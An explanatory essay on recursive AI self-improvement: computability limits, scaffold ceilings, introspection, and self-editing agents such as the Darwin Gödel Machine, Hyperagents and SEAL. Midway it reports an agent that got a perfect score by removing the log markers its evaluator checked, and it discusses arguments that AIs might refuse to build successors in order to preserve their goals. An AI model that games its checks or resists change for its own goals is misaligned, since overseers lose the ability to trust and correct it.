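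The supporting evidence is a bigger problem. Soares and Bensinger treat AlphaZero as a vindication because it surpassed human players so quickly. But people designed AlphaZero, and it never worked on its own design. Its success is good evidence that a system can surpass human ability without rewriting itself, at least in a narrow field, but little evidence of how fast a general AI would improve once it started doing AI research. If they are right about the order of events, preventing an AI from upgrading itself would not be enough to make it safe.

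### Whether a successor counts as the same machine

A defender of the old premise can reply that a machine does not improve by building a better one. AI₁ is as intelligent after creating AI₂ as it was before, just as parents don't become cleverer by having a clever child. The premise was about the machine itself, and each machine in the chain of successors keeps the level of intelligence its creator gave it.

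Rewriting oneself is hard to distinguish from building a successor, especially for neural networks, where a new architecture usually means a new model. Suppose a model designs a better network and starts the training run. When the run ends, the new weights go onto the old model's servers, with the same name, tools and file of notes. It would be accurate to say either that the model has upgraded itself or that it has built its own replacement.

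Drexler observes that people may naturally call a process "self modification" if the new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat the process as internal to the system. The commenter who proposed the emulation penalty used a stricter test, under which an agent has modified itself into another only if the new agent has the same hardware resources. The model in the example has modified itself by that test, but it would not have if the same weights had gone onto a larger set of servers. Under both tests, the label depends on how people install the new model, and the model's abilities could be the same whether or not the label applies.

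Ordinary programs have a similar problem. A program can safely edit a function it is not using, but editing the code that is currently running may crash it. Turchin therefore thinks that an AI would have to make a new copy to rewrite its core. It would then face what he calls the "parent and child" problem, in which the original may be unable to turn off the copy once it is running. So even a seed AI would probably have to build a successor to make its deepest changes. Smaller changes, such as editing the scaffold or training the existing weights a little more, leave most of the old system in place.

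An AI with goals might care whether its successor is the same machine. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers an AI that could either build a better system alongside itself or become one by retraining on new data. He argues that it should do neither if the result would not share its goals, and he sets aside the question of whether the result would be the same machine.

This works for an AI whose goal is simply that there should be more paper clips. It has no reason to care which machine makes them, and Salib allows that it might gladly accept replacement by a perfectly faithful successor. But an AI whose goal is to make paper clips *itself* would see no value in a successor's paper clips, unless the successor counts as the same machine. Salib thinks such self-referential goals are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards a system only for what it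 does itself. If so, the question of what counts as the same machine is hard to set aside. An AI that identified itself with its servers might welcome retraining but see a separate successor as a rival, even if both routes led to the same weights.

An AI might therefore refuse to improve itself or to build successors, which Chalmers would call a defeater. Salib thinks that most AIs able to self-improve would have good reasons to refuse. *AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong user bhauth, replies that people often go to college or have children knowing that it will probably change their values. It adds that if intelligent agents never made smarter successors with different goals, people would never create such an AI. These examples show that intelligence does not guarantee caution, but AIs might still be more cautious than people, who may be building AI because they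 underestimate the risk or fear that a rival will build it first.

For everyone else, the machine's identity matters much less. Chalmers's argument concludes only that AI++ will exist. If AI₅ cures a disease or shuts down a power grid, the result is the same whether AI₅ is AI₁ after four rewrites or a separate machine four generations later, with AI₁ still running and no smarter than when it was built.

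Some practical differences remain, such as the cost of a training run and whether the old machine keeps running, but people can settle those without deciding whether the old and new machines are the same one.

A much more plausible premise is that a machine cannot start a runaway if it can neither change itself nor help to build another. But this version covers far fewer machines. For example, a frozen model that answers programming questions for AI researchers is already helping to build its successors, even though it has never been given its own code.

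## Whether a fixed design sets a limit on intelligence

Under the old premise, a single machine's intelligence stays where its designers left it unless its design changes, even if successors can surpass their makers. A fixed design could limit what a machine can compute, what it can learn, or what it can do after its training stops. A machine could avoid one of these limits and still be subject to another.

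### What a fixed machine can compute

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. One table makes the machine add numbers, and another makes it sort a list. A table can itself be written on the tape as symbols, and Turing showed that a "universal" machine can read any other machine's table and carry out its steps. The universal machine's own rules never change, but it can do new things when a new table is written on its tape.

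Ordinary computers work in much the same way. Installing a chess program changes the contents of a laptop's memory but not the circuits of its processor. Imitating another machine takes extra time, but not necessarily much. F. C. Hennie and R. E. Stearns showed in 1966 that a universal machine with several tapes can imitate N steps of another machine in about N log N steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine it imitates. For a million steps, the logarithm is about 20.

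A language model with frozen weights can also act as a universal machine. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed this for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a single prompt. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) did the same for a Llama 4 model with a shorter list of rules.

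In the procedure, a long string of symbols serves as the memory. Software shows the model the first two symbols, and the model replies with the one or two symbols that a rule prescribes. The software adds the reply to the end of the string, moves along by one symbol and calls the model again. Imitating a universal Turing machine takes 1,857 rules, and the Llama model applied all of them correctly. Those rules cover every case, so the chain of calls can run any program, given enough time and a string that can keep growing.

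More surprisingly, Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from networks with random weights. Small helper networks learned to translate the symbols into and out of a code that suited the random network, which never changed. Above a certain size, random networks of several architectures got all 1,857 rules right. On this evidence, training makes a network easier to program, because people can use ordinary language instead of a specially constructed code, but it does not add to what the network can compute.

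Harder programs don't require a bigger network either, at least in theory. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer and proves that for every computable function there is a prompt that makes it compute that function. If a Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs on the order of t log t written steps, almost as few as if people could choose a transformer of any size for each task. Without written steps, a transformer of this kind cannot even tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

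In principle, a frozen model could run the program of a far more intelligent AI if someone put that program in its prompt. But someone would have to find the program first, and running it this way could be too slow to be useful, like working through a program on paper tape.

### What rewriting adds to a universal machine

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that, in one sense, an agent cannot escape the limits of its original program by rewriting itself. Let A be whatever source of answers the agent may consult, such as a database, and let C(A) be the set of yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to A can answer correctly on every input, however long it takes. The agent may rewrite its problem solver, memory, training code, evaluator and improver, provided that a program with access to A could carry out each change. If the whole process always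 finishes with the right answer to some task, that task was already in C(A).

A machine that never changes its design can produce every answer that a self-rewriting agent produces. The proof uses a universal machine, which stores the agent's entire state as data and carries out the agent's changes one at a time. When the agent rewrites its improver, only the universal machine's data changes. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so an agent cannot gain this ability by revising itself through ordinary computation.

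If the agent can also consult an outside resource E, the theorem limits it to tasks that some program could do using A and E together. The agent may then be able to do new tasks merely by forwarding questions to E, with its own code unchanged. This only works if E supplies something that no program with access to A could work out. Another computer program would not qualify, because the agent could in principle run it. A fixed set of training answers would not qualify either, because some program already contains those answers.

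Lu also considers information that computation alone cannot supply. Suppose a person privately picks one of two options, and everything the agent can observe is the same either way. The agent cannot find out which option the person picked by rewriting itself, however many times it does so, but one truthful message would be enough.

None of this limits how fast an agent can improve, because C(A) allows unlimited time and memory. A task that takes an agent's first version a million years and its tenth version a minute was in C(A) from the start. In Lu's example, an agent stores every answer it works out, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever, though no new task becomes computable. The theorem therefore refutes the old premise if the premise is about what a machine can compute at all, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's case for seed AI, which is mainly about speed.

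### What a fixed design can learn

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go from only the rules. Its designers chose the layout of its neural network and its learning rule beforehand, and neither changed during training. The weights started random, so at first it played random moves.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. Given a board position, the network produced a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. Before each move, a search program used the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times over, and arrived at better move probabilities, π. AlphaGo Zero played both sides to the end of the game and recorded the winner, z. Training then adjusted the weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

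l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term, in which c is a small constant, discourages large weights. The improved network then guided the search in the next games, so the search produced better moves for the network to learn from.

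Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher. The training rules stayed the same, but the network was part of the process that improved it, so that process got better as the network did. This is the kind of feedback that made seed AI seem special, and it happened without any rewriting of code.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. By then it was far stronger at Go than any of its designers. During training it rediscovered common human sequences of corner moves, and eventually it played previously unknown variations more often.

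Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's own network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The two players ended up at very different levels despite their shared architecture.

Architecture still affected playing strength. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four networks with different layouts on the same set of games. They measured playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. A newer kind of layer added over 600 points, and using one network for both moves and predictions, instead of two, added about another 600. A defender of the premise can fairly say that people made both changes and that AlphaGo Zero could not have.

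A fixed layout must also have some ceiling. The network has a finite number of weights, and a computer stores each one with a finite number of digits, so there are only finitely many possible versions of the network. With a given search program, one of them must play best. But the premise requires a ceiling close to the level at which the designers left the machine, and a finite number of versions is no reason to expect one. AlphaGo Zero's ceiling was high enough for it to go from random play to superhuman play.

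The clear rules of board games helped AlphaZero a great deal, and a system with a less reliable evaluator may stop improving much sooner.

### What a frozen model allows

If training stops, the weights become fixed too, but the surrounding software can still improve performance, as it did in AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues trained a second, larger version for 40 days. Its network alone, playing whichever move it rated most likely, had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo. With the weights unchanged, adding the search program, which is ordinary software, raised the rating by more than 2,000 points to 5,185, higher than that of any earlier version.

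People wrote that search program, but a coding assistant can write parts of its own scaffold. Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Bob Suh and Ryan Fortin examine how far this could take a frozen model in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They start with any process that revises something repeatedly and receives a score between 0 and 1. Let V(z₀) be the starting score and ηₜ the average gain in round t. If every round brings some gain, the gains cannot add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

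η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

On a scale that ends at 1, a system that starts at 0.4 has 0.6 left to gain, so at most twelve rounds can each add 0.05. If the process continues indefinitely, its gains must shrink toward zero. The same is true for any lower ceiling B. A system that gained at least a fixed positive amount c every round would gain at least Tc in T rounds and eventually pass any ceiling.

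This result holds partly because the score cannot exceed 100%, so it also applies to a system that rewrites its weights and architecture every night. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 record against AlphaGo Lee left no room for improvement on that measure, but a longer training run still produced a stronger player. The proof does not apply to a measure with no fixed maximum, such as the number of transactions a program can process per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect a plateau there too, but give only informal reasons.

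To apply the result to AI, they divide a system into its frozen weights, W, and its scaffold, C. They compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Changes to the workshop, such as a sharper tool, can let the same hands do more, but they do not make the hands more skilful.

One example is a coding agent working with a test that sometimes fails even when the code is correct, so the agent cannot tell whether its repairs work. If it writes a small script that runs the test in isolation and keeps the script for later rounds, it can check repairs that it could not check before. This expands the set of changes it can make, although its weights stay the same. In work by Xue and Yang, a strong model did better by designing its own improvement process than by following a prescribed one, while a medium-strength model did worse. This suggests that a model's gain from building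 its own scaffold depends on how capable the model is.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved that gains must shrink under a fixed ceiling, and they checked the algebra with the proof checker Lean. They assumed the two claims that connect this to real systems:

- Rewriting the scaffold can widen what a frozen model can reach.
- The weights set a maximum quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

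Nobody has measured either. If the second assumption is true, a frozen model must level off at or below V*(W). If the first is also true, its progress before then may be uneven.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding system solves 40% of a set of tasks, and no scaffold it could build would take its present weights beyond 80%. Suppose also that each round of changes to the scaffold closes half the remaining gap. After k rounds, its score is

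sₖ = 80 − 40 × (½)ᵏ

The gains halve each round, from 20 points to 10, 5 and 2.5. After the fourth round, a retrained model replaces the old one and raises the ceiling to 90%. For simplicity, the new model starts from the old one's score.

| Round | Ceiling (%) | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 40 | |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| 4 | 80 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
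| 5, after retraining | 90 | 83.75 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 90 | 86.875 | 3.125 |

With the old model, the fifth round would have added only 1.25 points. With the new ceiling, it adds five times as much, but the gains then start halving again. The halving is only an illustration, since the theorem limits how much a system can improve but doesn't determine how quickly it approaches that limit.

A frozen model could also start improving faster without retraining. Suppose the system's first scaffold limited it to 60%, and each round halved the remaining gap. Scores of 50%, 55% and 57.5% would make it look close to its limit. If it then wrote a tool that raised the limit to the full 80%, the next round would take it to 68.75%, a gain of 11.25 points with the same weights. For this reason, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want safety auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

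Retraining can lift such a ceiling without changing the architecture, so the ceiling is weak evidence that a machine must rewrite its architecture to improve.

### Evidence from coding agents

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent 55 real software problems from the public benchmark SWE-bench Lite, and up to four rounds to solve each one. They used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and varied what the agent learned about its previous attempt. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. An attempt's score was the fraction of the relevant tests it passed. They wrote their own scoring program, which at first rejected 23 of 50 solutions known to be correct, so they repaired it and chose a new set of problems.

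After the first attempt, Haiku's average score rose by 9.7 percentage points in the next round, then 3.6, then 3.3. Sonnet's rose by 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9. The gains shrank, as the theorem predicts for a long enough run, but there are simpler explanations. The agent couldn't improve its score on a problem it had already solved, and the remaining problems were fewer and harder each round. The software also stopped calling the model after a success, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done.

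The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Haiku solved 44–49% of the problems and Sonnet solved 85–89%, counting a problem as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. This fits the idea that better weights raise the limit. But the agent revised its answers inside a scaffold that people had fixed, so the experiment could not show whether rewriting the scaffold would have helped Haiku catch up.

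The second set of data came from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved batch of changes), the amount of changed code tended to fall from one commit to the next. On average, each commit was about 77% as large as the one before. But the figure was similar, about 86%, in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools. People usually make the big changes first and then polish, so shrinking changes are poor evidence that an AI has reached the limit of its weights.

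Running more copies of the model may not raise the ceiling either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best result from several workers can match the ceiling of the best worker but never exceed it. This limit applies to the best single result, so a group can still solve more of a set of tasks than any one member if its members succeed on different tasks and a reliable test picks out the successes. Without such a test, the group might have to vote. The researchers compared 30 workers, five runs each of six combinations of model and prompt, and at least half failed on 23 of the 55 problems. All the workers used models from one company, so a more varied group might do better.

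Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose testing their main hypothesis by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. The agent would start with no tools, then gain the ability to run tests, then to search the code, and finally to write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. Every version would attempt the same tasks and run for all the rounds, even after a success. The experimenters would record the gain in each round and the "coverage", the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in a given number of tries.

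If the hypothesis is right, better scaffolds will solve tasks that earlier ones could not, and only an agent that writes its own tools will raise its plateau during a run. If coverage is the same across scaffolds, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for those scaffolds. It is also wrong if every version slows down the way human programmers do, whatever tools it has. This experiment was specified but not run.

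Other researchers have let a frozen model change its own scaffold, with positive results in at least one case. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model proposes edits while the weights and the evaluator stay fixed. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which reported the positive results, a frozen DeepSeek model rewrites its scaffold with its reasoning mode on but does its tasks with that mode off, which helps to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of more thinking. Higher scores alone would not settle whether a fixed design limits intelligence, because a better scaffold may only help the model find sooner what it would have found with the old one after more tries. Measuring coverage would help to distinguish this from an ability to solve new problems.

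### Whether the final ceiling holds

The assumption of a final ceiling is hard to apply to a model that can use a computer. With enough time and memory, a frozen model can run any program, including one that trains a better network. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues count only scaffolds that the model can construct, so the ceiling must depend on how well the model can design them. In practice, it also depends on the model's computing power.

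Suppose a coding assistant writes a training program, runs it, and adds the resulting network to its scaffold as a tool, leaving its own weights unchanged. If the network counts as part of the scaffold, the limit on the assistant's intelligence includes whatever it can achieve with the network's help, which may be a great deal. If the network counts as a successor, the assistant's own limit may still be low even if the successor's is high.

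A scaffold that can change the model's weights avoids the assumed limit more directly. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a system in which a model generates material for its own training. But they point out that the model's performance on earlier tasks declines as the updates accumulate, which is a different obstacle.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edits them itself, without a training run. The model sees its graded answers, tests edits on practice problems and submits the ones that work. Its accuracy rose over eight consecutive sessions, so it is not bound by the ceiling for frozen weights. But in one family of models that were all allowed to rewrite their weights, only the largest improved. The smaller ones lacked the skill to benefit, and either made no edits or damaged themselves.

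## What AI systems have been able to change in themselves

A system that rewrites itself on purpose must be able to find out what it consists of. A coding assistant can easily read the files that make up its scaffold, but a model normally has no access to its weights while it runs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that self-improvement can continue without outside help only if the system can produce and use a full description of itself. They call this requirement the introspection threshold.

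### The introspection threshold

The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He thought that below a critical size, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, but above it a machine could build others equal or superior to itself. His design had a builder, a copier, a controller, and a tape that described all three. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. The builder then follows one copy to assemble a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to that machine.

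Programs can use the same trick. A "quine" is a program that prints its own source code, by filling in a template with a copy of that template. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the second recursion theorem. Take any procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. There is then some program e for which

run(e) = run(f(e))

where run(e) is whatever e computes. In effect, e can get hold of its own text and apply f to it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose an f with three parts. It simulates a program for at most T steps, evaluates the result (V) and modifies the program accordingly (M), so the next version is

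e′ = M(V(simulate(e, T)))

The time limit ensures that the procedure finishes. This shows that a program can inspect and rewrite itself, but the quality of the rewrites depends on V and M.

They then prove a result in the other direction, about what a self-modifying system must contain. It applies to a finite system that meets three conditions:

- **Self-contained.** Nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code.
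- **Directed.** The system works out each change from its current code and its inputs. Random changes don't count, nor do edits by someone else, but the inputs may include a reward from outside.
- **Complete.** It can write any chosen text at any chosen place in its code, leave the rest alone, and still be able to do so afterwards.

If someone asks such a system to change nothing, it must reproduce its entire code symbol for symbol. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, so the system must store a compressed description of its working parts, along with machinery to expand that description, much like von Neumann's tape and builder.

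The first step of this proof is open to question because it equates editing with writing out a complete new version. A person can correct one word in a long document without being able to recite it, and a program can overwrite a few bytes of a file it has never read in full. Such a program needs access to every part of itself, which is a weaker requirement than being able to produce the whole.

Self-containment also excludes most systems anyone would build. A coding assistant gets its scaffold files from the operating system, and an engineer could give a model a copy of its weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that a system with such help would not need the self-describing structure, but say its self-modification would not be autonomous. They may be right, but a company that wanted its AI to improve itself would presumably be willing to supply the files.

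The proposed threshold, that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure, remains a conjecture. Another of their theorems shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible rewritten program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. So even a system that knew every detail of its own code would sometimes have to run a new version to find out how good it was, and a finite test could still mislead it.

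### Opaque weights

A common objection to self-rewriting AI is that trained networks are too opaque to edit by hand. A programmer can look up a function by name, but nothing in a list of weights marks the ones that matter for long division, so reading the weights would not help a system much. The full list would also be too long to read at once. At one weight per token, a model with 27 billion weights would fill a million-token context window 27,000 times, though a self-description need not list every weight.

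Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, has made them somewhat less opaque. In work that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review, Ferrando and colleagues found internal features that distinguish things a model knows about from things it doesn't. Changing those features altered how often the model made things up. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a "J-space", an internal workspace in which a model can recognise a risk or reason through several steps before it produces any output. But these findings concern the activity that a particular input sets off, and locating a concept in that activity falls far short of knowing which weights to change to make a model better at research.

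The evidence on models' self-knowledge is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on judgments about language and found no such advantage. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and approximate form of self-knowledge.

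An AI system can change itself with only partial knowledge of how it works. The 27-billion-weight model that edited itself used trial and error, without a complete description of its own weights or proof that an edit would help. Most self-editing experiments also use trial and error, and most of those apply it to the scaffold, where the system can read what it is changing.

### Agents that edit their scaffolds

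An early example from the era of language models is STOP, the "self-taught optimizer" of Zelikman and colleagues. It used a language model to improve a program that improved other programs, then applied that program to itself. It worked on small algorithmic puzzles, not general software. Gödel Agent, another early system, could change parts of its own code in memory while running, but not the model that the code called.

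*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that could do ordinary programming and used that ability to write new versions of itself. It began with tools for opening and overwriting files and running commands. After each round, the software tested the newest version on several benchmarks. The best version so far then looked through the records of its predecessors, chose an improvement and wrote the next version.

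"Best" included speed and cost. Each version received a score of

U = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds, and a penalty for running out of time. An agent that solved half its problems, at $2 and two minutes each, would score 0.60. Under this formula, cutting the cost by $2 is worth as much as raising accuracy by ten percentage points.

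Over 15 rounds, the agent's accuracy on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The run cost about $7,000. Accuracy reached 47% in round 9, fell to 27% in round 13 and peaked in round 14. Some of this variation is probably noise, because 50 problems is a small sample. The researchers also used the same problems to choose versions and to measure them, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the best version. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

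The useful changes were fairly ordinary engineering. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so the agent wrote tools that edit just the relevant lines. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a particular name. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent improved little. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the whole agent averaged only 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. A better scaffold seems to help most when the model lacks suitable tools, which fits the idea that frozen weights limit what a scaffold can add.

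**The Darwin Gödel Machine.** An agent that always builds on its best version can get stuck, because a useful change may lower its score until a later change complements it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of agents and branches from many of them. The system favours parents that score well and have few offspring. Each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which joins the archive if it still works. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, presents it in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* as a more feasible alternative to Schmidhuber's requirement for proof.

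The system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, according to a Hugging Face summary of *Darwin Godel Machine*. A comparable open-source agent built by people scored 53.0%, so the experiment brought a weak agent close to the level of a good human design, but not above it. On Polyglot, a cheaper coding benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents never changed.

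In one experiment, an agent exploited its evaluator. The researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run tools, so they scored the agents with code that looked for certain markers in the logs. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

**Judging a family of agents.** An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin system, therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

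family success rate = successes / (successes + failures)

Suppose agent A passes 60% of its own tests and its family as a whole passes 40%, while agent B passes 50% and its family passes 70%. The system would tend to branch from B. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, especially its tools, during a task instead of between rounds of testing.

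**Editing without task scores.** Running every new agent on dozens of problems takes most of the time and money in these experiments. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) leaves those tests out of the improvement loop. Its system, ELITE, proposes several improvements to an agent and builds each one separately from the same parent. Simple scripts discard any version that won't run or lacks a required part. ELITE then reads the remaining versions, looks for changes that complement or conflict with each other, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones.

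In later tests on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent scored 85.6%, up from 60.0%. From the same starting point, the Darwin system reached 86.7% and the Huxley system 88.3%, but ELITE took about a ninth of the Darwin system's time and a third of the Huxley system's. ELITE still needed some checks, and its performance collapsed when the researchers removed the scripts that provided them.

ELITE's success suggests that self-knowledge helps systems that can get it. An agent that can read its own code can often tell a good change from a bad one without testing either on real tasks. No one can yet read a model's weights this way, so the result doesn't carry over to changes in weights.

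### Changing the part that makes the changes

The Darwin system could edit its agents' code, but the agents could not change the prompt used to examine their failures and decide what to improve. People had written that prompt for coding tasks. This setup suited coding agents because getting better at coding also made them better at editing themselves. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own program.

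In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put two agents into one editable program. A "task agent" does the work, and a "meta agent" changes the program, including its own code. The first version had only tools for running commands and editing files, and it was told to modify any part of its own code.

The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin system's. It had a clearer advantage outside coding, on tasks that included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training. For the reward task, the agents practised on a walking robot, and the researchers then tested them on making it raise its body as high as possible.

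| Method | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin system, original | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin system, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to use that format. A fairer comparison is with a reviewing agent built by people, which scored 0.630. The system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin system was not statistically significant in either task. On this evidence, it did at least as well as the hand-adapted system without needing people to adapt it.

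Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the meta agent had improved in a general way by moving it to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent that began with a score of zero. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0. Meta agents from the earlier runs achieved 0.630 when moved with their task agents, and 0.620 when they started from the original task agent. Moving only the task agent gave a gain of 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes changes.

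The improved meta agents had written themselves a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. One memory entry recorded that the previous change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and a later entry described a correction. The record and memory are general aids to improvement, which helps explain why they worked on a new task. But they mainly gave the agents a head start. When the researchers let every part keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced agents reached 0.640 and beginners reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

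**An agent for AI research.** *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that does machine-learning work. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve pieces of code within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps a rewrite only if it gets better results on data that the research agent never sees. If the budget weren't fixed, an agent could look better just by using a larger one.

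In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. These benchmark results are better evidence of general improvement than a higher score on the selection tasks would be.

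Most of the changes concerned how the agent searched and what it remembered. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final version switched among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It also gave the model a short summary instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter. One new rule was meant to keep the agent from picking solutions that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over their tests, it never changed which solution the agent picked.

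The main run was not entirely self-improvement, because the outer-loop agent was Weco's human-built one throughout, and it used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, than the research agent's Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues then tested self-improvement more directly by putting an improved research agent in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs of 50 steps, its average result was 0.780, against 0.782 for the human-built agent. They called this inconclusive. It shows that an agent produced by the loop could run the loop without obvious harm, but not that it ran the loop better than the human-built agent.

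### Changing the weights

Researchers have long had ways to adjust a model's weights while people are using it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* sorts these methods by how much of the model they change. Some adjust only the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Others train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, and a few update the entire network. A vision model trained on clear photographs might adjust itself this way when given foggy ones. It has no correct answers to learn from, so a common method is to change the weights until its predictions become more confident. This can make the model more robust, but it can also make it more confident in a mistake.

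In these methods, people choose the signal and the procedure, and the model has little influence over what it learns. SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), gives it more influence. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of things that follow from the text. The software trains the model on this material, then tests it with questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. Material that leads to better answers earns a reward, so the model gradually learns to write more useful material.

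In SEAL, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% after learning to write its own training material. That was slightly better than its score with material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The architecture, the training method and the questions used to judge the material stayed the same. SEAL also tends to lose what it learned earlier, so it is far from a model that can keep adding to its knowledge indefinitely.

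A model that trains on its own output can also degrade. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang discuss "model collapse", in which each generation trains on text from the previous one and loses some of the variety in the original data. SEAL is partly protected because its lessons start from passages that people wrote and the questions penalize useless lessons. Without these protections, it would be harder to distinguish a system's learning from drift.

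These experiments also differ in how much of the change the model can interpret. In SEAL, the training material was readable but the resulting update was not, whereas in ELITE the edit itself was readable and served as the main evidence.

### Training code and kernels

A system can also work on the software that trains its successor. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The software that trains Gemini includes kernels, which are small routines that run directly on AI chips. AlphaEvolve made one of these kernels 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

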